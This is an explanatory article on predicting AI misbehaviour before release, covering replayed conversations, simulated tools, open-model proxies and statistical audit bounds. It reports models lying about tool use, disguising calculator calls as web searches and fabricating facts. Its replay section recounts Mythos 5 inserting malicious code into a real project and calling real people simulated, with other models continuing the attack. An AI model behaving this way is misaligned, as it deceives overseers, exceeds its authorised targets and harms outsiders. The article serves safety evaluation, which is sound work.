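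The four releases allow three forecasts, each from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", prompts from real use that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

Challenging Prompts exist for nine kinds of harmful content, so the three releases give 27 cases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall.

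| Change in the real rate | Cases | Deployment simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

For large changes, the simulation was clearly better. But three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where none of the models produced violations in response to the prompts, so the method predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. For small changes, neither method did much better than guessing.

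The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. The correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates was 0.91 across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour and a release.

This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, and any method that predicts higher rates for the common kinds will score well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates reused as predictions.

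In the formal comparison for GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. The table shows four of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
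| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it predicted that fabricated facts and calculator hacking would fall, and both rose. In the overall score, the gain on lying about tools nearly cancels the loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining loss.

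The simulation was closer to the real new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes, but they can't tell before the release which misbehaviours will change that much. A forecast of a large change could therefore be correct or an error in the simulation.

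### The preregistration and its changes

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and statistical tests before the release so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They later changed the forecasts once and corrected the analysis once.

| Version | Date | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First registration | 6 March 2026, before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
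| Amended forecasts | 20 April, after the release | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | After seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team amended the forecasts after making the simulation more realistic, but did not change the hypotheses, the scoring or the list of misbehaviours. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates used for validation until the next day, so the amendment did not fit the forecasts to those rates. However, only the March forecasts existed before the release, and they did not significantly beat either alternative.

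The corrections fixed two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. One was an error in calculating the Challenging Prompts estimates. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rate look like a much worse forecast than it was. Williams and colleagues say that the final result against Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmation, even though its p-value is below 0.05.

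They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, and their search of real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes the search would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

The evidence that the search works comes from one earlier case. GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a web search. The same kind of search, run later on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, found the behaviour, so running it before the release would have alerted OpenAI. This shows that replays can reveal behaviour that is new to the target model, but calculator hacking was fairly common, and a rarer behaviour would be harder to find.

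### Prefix error and environment error

A forecast can be wrong because the old model's prefixes differ from those the new model will meet, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own conversations. The ratio of the real rate to the forecast then splits into two factors:

real rate / rate(5.4 → 5.2) = [ real rate / rate(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ rate(5.4 → 5.4) / rate(5.4 → 5.2) ]

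The first factor holds the model and the source of the prefixes fixed, so any difference must come from the simulated environment or from chance. The second holds the model and the environment fixed and varies only the prefixes. The two factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The prefixes changed the rate of any misbehaviour by at most a factor of about 2.5, and the largest errors came mainly from the environment. The forecast for calculator hacking, for example, was 21 times too low, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that most environment errors arose because they generated replies with different software from the real product's, and they have since fixed this mismatch.

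This is encouraging for replays, because a developer can improve the environment but can't obtain the new model's conversations in advance. But the comparison covers only two neighbouring models from one company, with largely the same product and users. The factor could exceed 2.5 for other pairs of models. In the earlier example with calm and heated conversations, the prefix error alone was a factor of 3.

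The prefix factor also mixes two causes, the differences between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's earlier replies and the changes over time in what users asked about. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest taking prefixes from the most recent weeks.

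Chance adds further error to estimates of rare misbehaviours. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 cases per 100,000, or fewer than three cases in the roughly 200,000 conversations available from GPT-5.2. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### One reply or a long task

Stopping after one reply limits the prefix error. Every prefix is a real conversation, and the grader scores the target's reply before the target can change the conversation's course. If the replay continued, someone would have to simulate the user's answers, and any mistake in them would affect later turns. Some prefixes contain only a user's first message, so none of the old model's text can influence the reply.

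A one-reply replay misses harm that the target itself builds up over several turns, and it can't show how users will adapt to the new model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but those experiments used ordinary chats.

A single turn by a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the old model's recorded results soon stop matching the new model's actions. Suppose the old model edited one file, ran the tests and saw three failures. The new model edits a different file and runs the same tests. Returning the three recorded failures could make a successful fix look useless, and the new model might then try something riskier. Giving the new model real tools would avoid this problem, but an untested model could do real damage, which the simulation is meant to predict in advance.

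Williams and colleagues instead had another language model produce the tool results. They took about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn, and used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools. The simulator could consult several sources:

- the original run, so that it could return the recorded result for an identical command
- a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside access
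- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only versions of network services

In a test of realism, another GPT-5.4 received a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these sources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

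This is a large improvement, but a good result on the test doesn't guarantee accurate rates for rare misbehaviour. Suppose the simulated tools go visibly wrong in 1 in 1,000 tasks and the judge always notices. The share of simulated endings the judge picks would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. But if each of those faults caused misbehaviour, they would add 100 cases per 100,000 tasks.

In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 redid its own coding tasks with simulated tools. Its misbehaviour rates were about the same as in the real runs, with the difference just within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the environment was realistic for GPT-5.4, but weaker evidence that it would be realistic for a model that works differently. The record of the original run is less useful when the new model takes another path.

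### Public conversations instead of private ones

Only the developer has the private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last reply to replace the original in 100,000 of these conversations.

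Estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The target models were the same, so the difference comes from using prefixes from much older models and different users. This increase in error is modest for a gap of two to three years. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

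For misaligned behaviour, the grader normally reads the target's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for these behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) analysed five models instead of three and found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. The effect depends on the behaviour. The error roughly tripled for concealing uncertainty, probably because the grader can often detect it only by comparing the answer with the reasoning.

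WildChat works much less well for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six such behaviours than for the rest. They did not smooth these ratios, so a few behaviours with almost no recorded cases may account for much of the difference. Still, the weakness is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled have at most two user messages.

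They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and for these the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. Both methods may measure how well the models behave in general. Nobody could check whether the misalignment rates themselves were right without the other companies' private data.

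### Inserted and resampled reasoning

In a replay, the target continues from text it might never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied how models react to such text within their own reasoning. It used fictional scenarios in which a model may blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, and inserted sentences meant to discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

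Some of the inserted sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model's reasoning or from a different run of the same model. For comparison, the researchers had the model continue many times from the insertion point and kept the continuations with the intended meaning. The table gives the share of insertions that had no visible effect on the text immediately after them.

| Source of the sentence | No effect, blackmail | No effect, reporting wrongdoing |
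|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| Same model, resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% |

The sentences differed more in their effect on the final decision. Those from the first three sources hardly changed how often the model went on to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, while resampled sentences reduced the rate by up to 100%.

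Whether a model ignores an inserted sentence seems to depend more on how well the sentence fits the preceding text than on which model wrote it. In the blackmail scenario, a sentence from another run of the same model was ignored as often as one from a different model. Replayed conversations should have less of this problem, because the old model wrote each reply for that conversation. The problem is more likely when an evaluator edits a prefix to test an idea. If an inserted warning has no effect, the model may have ignored it only because it didn't fit.

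Longer passages can have a strong influence even when the target would probably not have written them. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions where the hint worked, and for each they selected a piece of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the same model each question without the hint, along with openings of different lengths from that reasoning. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the opening got longer, and the rise was usually gradual.

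The model with the hint and the model without it are in effect two policies, so the experiment is a small-scale replay. The second policy reproduced the first one's bias. Since the researchers selected cases where the hint had worked, the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in general.

### Replaying an attack from another model's history

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later replayed the incident with other models.

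The researchers stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and had the model summarise its work, as agents often do when a task gets too long for their memory. They removed misleading wording, such as descriptions of real people as simulated. In some versions they added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Ten models, including Mythos 5, then continued from the summary 225 times each, while another model simulated the tools.

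Across all the runs, 42% continued the attack, which includes preparing further steps. Mythos 5 did so in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, but it also mentioned more often that it might be being tested, which may partly explain why. Several other models, including GPT-5.5, frequently continued the attack even though they said, when asked separately, that it would harm a real person.

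These values measure what the other models do when started from Mythos 5's prefix, but not how often they would reach that position themselves. The same researchers also built 100 new hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts that included no attack on an outsider. In these, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and GPT-5.5 in none.

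The two experiments measure slightly different things, because the replays also counted preparation as an attack. But the inherited history probably explains part of the contrast for GPT-5.5. In the new exercises, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles as the reason for not going further. In the replays, Mythos 5 had already found a target and was ready to submit the code.

Anthropic raises the same concern about its own replays of separate incidents, where a model may simply continue harmful behaviour already in the transcript. In one experiment, it measured how quickly recent turns can outweigh an instruction. It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed targets, and varied how many turns Mythos 5 took between the reminder and the harmful action.

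| Turns after the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Replaying a model from its own transcript can also correct an impression based on a single run. In one of the incidents, an unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real. When Anthropic resampled from that transcript, the model continued the attack in most runs, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

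Simulated tools are another difficulty, because a model may notice that they aren't real. In the new exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up, and Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their main replay results for a similar reason. But such statements don't prove that a model would behave better in reality, since Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated during the original incident.

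To turn a replay result into a forecast for ordinary use, an evaluator also needs the chance that the target reaches the position on its own:

rate of continued attacks from such positions = chance of reaching one × chance of continuing from there

Suppose the target model continues the attack in 42% of replays but reaches a comparable position in only 1 of 1,000 tasks. Its overall attack rate is then 0.042%. If it reaches that position in 1 of 10 tasks, the rate is 4.2%. The replays would look the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to estimate the chance of reaching the position from tasks that the model starts itself.

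## Using an open model to test a closed one

An outsider can give a closed model tasks and read its replies, but every query costs money, and the weights and usually the token probabilities stay hidden. Anyone can download and run an open model, so auditors use one as a proxy in three ways:

- As a stand-in, the open model's rollouts or predictions replace the closed model's.
- As a scorer, the open model judges what the closed model did.
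- As a guide, the open model helps to choose the inputs, and the closed model supplies every outcome.

A poor proxy does the most damage as a stand-in and the least as a guide.

### Copies that match most answers but miss a disparity

An auditor can improve a stand-in by training it on the closed model's answers. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured how many answers an auditor needs to detect unfairness this way. They audited a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, having made it unfair by flipping some of its training labels for comments aimed at marginalised groups.

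They measured unfairness with AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The target's AUROC differed by about 0.14 between groups.

The copy was a version of BERT, a small open language model. After a few hundred queries, its scores for individual comments closely matched the target's and ranked the comments in nearly the same order. But it reproduced the disparity between groups only after about 500 to 750 queries. Before that, its scores often showed correctly which group was at a disadvantage but were badly wrong about the size of the gap.

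A copy can match nearly all of the target's answers and still miss a disparity, because mistakes about a small group hardly affect the overall agreement rate. Suppose 95% of harmless comments concern group A and 5% concern group B. The target wrongly flags 10% of the comments about A and 40% of those about B. A copy flags the same comments about A, but only a quarter of the comments about B that the target flags. It then agrees with the target on 98.5% of comments, yet it flags 10% of the comments about each group and so shows no disparity.

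Hartmann and colleagues therefore train two copies. Both must match the target's known scores within a small tolerance, but one has the largest disparity that training can find and the other has the smallest. Their estimate is the midpoint of the two disparities, and they next query the target on the comments where the copies disagree most. For the toxicity classifier, the average error fell below 0.02 after 144 queries. A single copy would still have been inaccurate after several times as many, and random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956.

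The auditor still uses the two copies in place of the target on every comment that wasn't queried. The range between them is trustworthy only if a model like BERT can behave like the target. For the toxicity classifier, the range contained the true disparity more than 95% of the time. It did so less often for GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model that inferred people's occupations from short biographies. Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating the range as a guarantee when the models differ this much.

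The results for GPT-4.1-mini were also weaker because the average error after 250 queries, 0.022, was large compared with the true disparity between men and women, which was only 0.02 to 0.045. After 100 queries, the copies gave an average error of 0.098, worse than the 0.058 from balanced random sampling.

### Planted flaws in clinical models

A close overall fit can also hide a specific flaw. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke. They then made three flawed versions of each model, planting one flaw in each version: a risk that was too low for some subgroup, a reversed effect of a known risk factor, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. GPT-6 Astra queried all 32 models without being told which had flaws. For each model, it wrote a formula to imitate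 the predictions and a separate list of suspected problems.

The formulas reproduced the predictions with an average R² of 0.976, so they accounted for 97.6% of the variation between patients, but they could still have omitted the flaws. The models predict log-odds, a scale on which a change of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. One of the planted subgroup flaws lowered the log-odds by 1 for 7% of patients. A formula that omits only this flaw and is otherwise perfect has a mean squared error of 0.07 × 1² = 0.07. If the log-odds have a variance of 2, its R² is 1 − 0.07/2 = 0.965, which is above the study's threshold of 0.95.

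For comparison, a conventional formula fitted by an analyst's method had an average R² of 0.959. It allowed only two interactions between risk factors, and neither matched any of the planted subgroups.

Liu and Yang judged the formulas only on overall fit, so their study doesn't show which flaws the copies missed. They checked the lists of problems for the planted flaw and found it in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were for one model, in which they had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are). This was the weakest of the reversed effects, at 0.29 on the log-odds scale. The others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75.

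The lists also contained many minor or false problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check against the model, 60% failed, mostly because the effect was real but small. About 15% described something the program couldn't find in the model at all. An auditor can test each report with more queries, so such a list is a useful source of leads. However, the prompt had named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple script written for those three found all 24 flaws.

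These models were also much easier to imitate than a language model. Each takes 25 numbers about a patient and returns one number, and the auditor could test many invented patients at once. A chatbot has too many possible inputs to cover this way, so a copy that matches it on every tested prompt may still differ on the next one.

### Scoring a closed agent's actions

Using an open model as a scorer avoids part of this problem because the closed model still chooses its own actions. Zhao and colleagues use one to give each proposed action up to four scores, including the two described earlier.

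| Score | What the open model computes | Mistake it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Probability of "yes" when asked whether the action is correct | An action that is wrong as a whole |
| Teacher forcing | Log-probability of the exact values the agent filled in | A wrong value |
| Request-PMI | Teacher forcing score minus the same score with the user's request hidden | A value that the request doesn't support |
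| Tool-choice competition | Whether the agent's tool is more probable than similar tools | The wrong tool |

Request-PMI corrects for values that are likely whatever the user asked. Suppose an agent books a flight on 14 March in economy class. The open model gives "economy" a probability of 0.90 with the request and 0.85 without it, so its score is ln(0.90 / 0.85) = 0.06. It gives the date a probability of 0.5 with the request and 0.001 without it, for a score of 6.2. Teacher forcing alone would rate "economy" higher, although the request supports the date far more strongly.

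The verdict's largest advantage over the agent's stated confidence was on hard programming problems. On 139 solutions by a closed agent, the verdict had an AUROC (the chance that a correct solution gets a higher score than an incorrect one) of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for stated confidence. The scorer was a large open model. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, the verdict's average lead over stated confidence was only 0.022 across five other datasets.

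The best score also varied with the task. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-32B as the scorer.

| Task | Verdict | Teacher forcing | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to operate simulated apps (AppWorld) | 0.894 | not applicable | 0.788 |
| Calling functions (BFCL v3) | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.636 |
| Calling functions that feed into each other (NESTFUL) | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.620 |
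| Calling functions when a required detail is missing | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.528 |

When a required detail was missing, the verdict was hardly better than guessing. Teacher forcing can do worse than guessing when the usual value is the wrong one. For example, if a customer wants a parcel held at a depot and the agent enters "home delivery", the open model may assign the wrong entry a higher probability than the right one. Higher-scoring entries are then wrong more often. An auditor can reverse the score, but needs labelled examples from the same kind of task to know when to do so.

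When the kind of mistake was unknown, the safest choice was to average the ranks from the verdict and teacher forcing, after any such reversal. Across six datasets, this average was never more than 0.019 below the best available score, while either score alone could fall 0.165 or more below it.

The method has other limits. For three agents from two other model families, the verdict roughly tied with stated confidence on function calls, though request-PMI beat it on another dataset. The method also doesn't suit tasks like those in tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, because agents there often fail by leaving out a necessary action, which leaves nothing to score. And the open model can't detect an error that depends on a fact missing from the context.

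Zhao and colleagues also showed an agent the scores while it worked and, as a control, showed it random numbers instead. On command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 39.9% to 51.8% with the scores and to 44.0% with random numbers. On AppWorld, it rose from 59.5% to 73.1% with the scores and to 72.7% with random numbers, so the AppWorld gain is not evidence that the scores were accurate.

### Plausibility to the proxy is not the target's probability

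Teacher forcing gives log q(a | h), where q(a | h) is the open model's probability for action a in context h. The calculation doesn't use the closed agent's probability, p(a | h). Suppose the closed agent sends refunds to the customer's original card in 98% of runs and to a new account in 2%, and the open model gives these actions probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25. The open model's probabilities would be the same if the agent chose the new account half of the time. They therefore can't show how often the agent will choose the new account, and they can't replace p(a | h) in an importance weight.

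AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a high AUROC doesn't give the agent's success rate. To estimate that rate, the auditor still needs known outcomes for a random sample of the agent's own actions. Prediction-powered inference can supplement those outcomes with the scores. The scores alone are more useful for choosing which actions a person should review. On one set of function calls, 37% of all the agent's calls were correct, compared with 52% of the highest-scoring half.

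### Why a poor guide does not bias the estimate

When the open model only helps to choose the inputs, the auditor sets the probability of choosing each one and therefore knows it exactly. Let a pool contain N inputs, let f_i be the closed model's outcome on input i (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), and let q_i be the probability of choosing that input on each draw. The auditor divides each observed outcome by N × q_i and averages the results. As with weighted rollouts, the selection probability cancels from the expected value of each term:

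sum over i of q_i × f_i / (N × q_i) = (1/N) × sum over i of f_i = failure rate in the pool

The proxy affects only q_i, so even a very poor proxy doesn't bias the estimate, provided that q_i is above zero for every input on which the closed model can fail. Unlike the importance weights for whole rollouts, these weights can be computed without token probabilities from either model.

The quality of the proxy still affects the precision of the estimate. Suppose the closed model fails on 10 inputs in a pool of 1,000. An open model flags 50 inputs as risky, and the auditor makes 100 draws from these and 100 from the rest. The flagged inputs include all 10 failures if the proxy is good and none if it is bad.

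| How the auditor chooses | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0% | 0.70 points |
| With the good proxy | 1.0% | 0.21 points |
| With the bad proxy | 1.0% | 0.97 points |

With the bad proxy, the standard error is about 40% larger than with random choice. The increase is this small only because half of the draws still come from inputs the proxy didn't flag. If the auditor instead takes 99.9% of the draws from the flagged inputs, the bad proxy makes the audit useless. About 1 audit in 475 would find a failure and report a failure rate of 475%, and nearly all the others would report zero. The average over many audits would still be 1%, but an auditor runs only one. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) gives a similar warning about importance sampling in vehicle tests, where there may be too few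 tests for an accurate estimate.

### Small models as guides for large ones

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* tested this approach on text classification. It never draws the same input twice, so the probabilities change after each draw, and the weight of the m-th outcome becomes

1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × [ 1 / ((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1 ]

where M is the total number of labels and q_m is the probability with which the m-th input was chosen from those left. If all the remaining inputs are equally likely, q_m is 1 / (N − m + 1), every weight is 1 and the estimate is an ordinary average.

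The proxies were versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the targets were the same two models with different prompts. With the same number of labels, the estimate's error was typically 32% lower than when the examples to label were chosen at random. The 7B proxy worked well even for the 70B target.

The paper also compares using a proxy as a guide with using it as a stand-in for the real labels. In the stand-in version, the proxy predicts the correct label for every input in the pool, and the estimate uses these predictions. With the same kind of proxy, this version did much worse in most of the tests because the proxy's mistakes entered the estimate itself.

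The guide failed in one case, where the 70B model guided the test of its own few-shot version on sentences from film reviews. Wrong labels in the dataset caused the failure. Of the 45 sentences on which the target did worst, 75% were mislabelled. When the guide and the target are both confident of the same answer, the auditor rarely chooses that sentence, so it gets a large weight if chosen. If its label is wrong, a large error gets that large weight. The 7B guide worked well on the same data, perhaps because it was less confident.

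These experiments scored the target by the probability it gave to the correct label. Outsiders often can't see that probability, but they can score each answer as right or wrong instead, and the weights stay the same.

### Choosing road tests with a simplified vehicle

Engineers who test automated vehicles face a similar problem, because the software is often closed and crashes are rare. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, use a simplified model of a vehicle to choose the tests. In their case study, another car cuts in front, and a scenario consists of the gap between the cars and their relative speed. They rate each scenario by

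criticality = chance that the simplified vehicle crashes × how often the scenario occurs on real roads

Most tests come from a library of highly critical scenarios, chosen in proportion to this rating. A small share, ε, comes from all the other scenarios, each equally likely to be chosen. The vehicle under test drives each chosen scenario, and each result gets a weight equal to the scenario's frequency on real roads divided by its probability of selection. The simplified vehicle's crashes affect only how scenarios are selected.

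The share ε keeps the selection probability above zero for scenarios that are safe for the simplified vehicle but dangerous for the real one. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) also requires this. If the two vehicles differ a lot, the estimate stays unbiased but the engineers need more tests. Feng and colleagues reduce the number of tests by updating the simplified vehicle with the results of the first real ones, which made the evaluation a further 10 to 100 times faster.

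Even a perfect guide can't correct a wrong estimate of how often each scenario occurs on real roads. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the engineers assume, their estimate of the crash rate from cut-ins will be too low, however many tests they run.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, checked their traffic model before using it. They simulated whole trips at Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. For the test, they made the surrounding cars perform dangerous moves more often than normal and weighted the results to correct for the difference.

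The tested vehicle software, the open-source Autoware.Universe, crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also exposed a fault that made the software stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and its developers then fixed the fault. Because the software crashed about every 330 miles, ordinary simulated driving would also have measured the rate quickly. Importance sampling would save far more driving when testing a vehicle as safe as a human driver, which would crash about once in 330,000 miles.

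### RareTrap: when the proxy defines the inputs

In the vehicle tests, real traffic sets the frequency of each input. RareTrap, a method for finding rare behaviour in closed language models, uses a small open model as a proxy to define those frequencies. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) draw 200 random numbers and use the open model's numerical representations of its tokens to convert them into 40 tokens from its vocabulary. The resulting text is the prompt for the closed model, which writes every reply. The behaviour of interest is an extremely long or repetitive reply.

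Direct sampling would need thousands of prompts to find a few such replies, so RareTrap approaches them in stages. It sends 1,000 prompts and keeps the 10% with the longest replies. Small changes to these prompts then produce a new set of 1,000 whose replies are all at least that long. The procedure repeats until enough replies pass the final threshold, and the estimate is

0.1^(number of completed stages) × share of the last set that passes the threshold

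For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the final threshold was 6,000 tokens. The intermediate thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and about 23.3% of the last set passed the final one. The estimate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.233 = 0.000233. It took 3,700 queries, and direct sampling with that many would have found fewer than one such reply on average. In four tests on more common behaviour, the estimates agreed with direct sampling.

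The rate applies only to prompts generated this way. The table shows how the estimated share of replies of at least 20,000 tokens changes when the prompts come from the target's own vocabulary and token representations instead of those of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model.

| Target | Prompts built from the target itself | Prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
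| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the rate differs by a factor of almost 60, and for Mistral-7B the difference is in the opposite direction. The two columns measure the same target on different inputs, so neither is a wrong estimate of the other. More queries would make each number more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

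Comparisons between targets may be more stable if every target gets prompts from the same proxy. Eshra and colleagues tested two recent open models with prompts from each of two small proxies. With both proxies, Qwen3.8-27B wrote overlong replies more often than Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, and Nemotron repeated itself more often than Qwen. But Nemotron's repetition rate was 1.2 times Qwen's with one proxy and 7 times Qwen's with the other, and two models are too few to show that rankings usually stay the same across proxies.

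We can learn little about ordinary use from these rates, and Eshra and colleagues explicitly don't present them as estimates of it. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that they were unusual. Reweighting the results can't produce a rate for ordinary use, because nobody knows how often real users would write these prompts, most of which they would probably never write. An outsider who wants such a rate can start from a pool of real requests, such as the public conversations in WildChat, and let an open model choose which to send. The estimate then applies to that pool, whichever open model made the choice.

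## What an outside audit can claim without the weights

Suppose an auditor wants to report how often a closed model gives harmful replies. 3,000 replies from that model support a much stronger claim than a million from an open proxy. Running the proxy takes only computing time, while replies from the closed model cost money and may need the company's permission.

### A million proxy rollouts against 3,000 direct queries

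If the proxy gives 100 harmful replies in a million rollouts, its harm rate is 0.01%. To say anything about the target, the auditor must also assume a limit on how much the two models differ. If the total variation distance between their replies to these requests is at most 0.02, the target can give harmful replies at most 2 percentage points more often than the proxy:

highest possible target rate = 0.01% + 2% = 2.01%

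The lowest possible rate is zero. A billion proxy rollouts would measure the 0.01% more precisely but leave the 2% unchanged.

Even a distance of 0.02 is optimistic. It means that someone who sees one reply, equally likely to come from either model, can name the right model at most 51% of the time. Models from different developers are probably much easier to tell apart. The auditor also can't establish such a small distance by comparing samples, because long replies almost never repeat.

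Direct queries need no assumption about a second model. If the target's harm rate is p, the chance that n independent queries produce no harmful reply is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if an auditor runs n queries and none shows the behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 3,000 clean queries, the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a clean sample of that size would occur only about 5% of the time, and at higher rates it would be rarer still, so the auditor can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence.

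| Clean direct queries | Upper bound on the harm rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 148 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

So 148 clean replies from the target give as low a bound as the million proxy rollouts. Sheahan and Carroll use the calculation in the last row to describe how rare a behaviour they could detect with their 100,000 replayed conversations. The bound rises if the sample contains harmful replies. With 3,000 queries, it is 0.16% after one harmful reply and 0.21% after two.

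### What a clean sample leaves open

The bound applies to the average over the kind of requests the auditor sampled. Suppose one request in 10,000 always leads to a harmful reply, so anyone who knows that request can get the reply every time. The average rate is 0.01%, and an auditor who samples 3,000 requests at random has a 74% chance of missing the problem.

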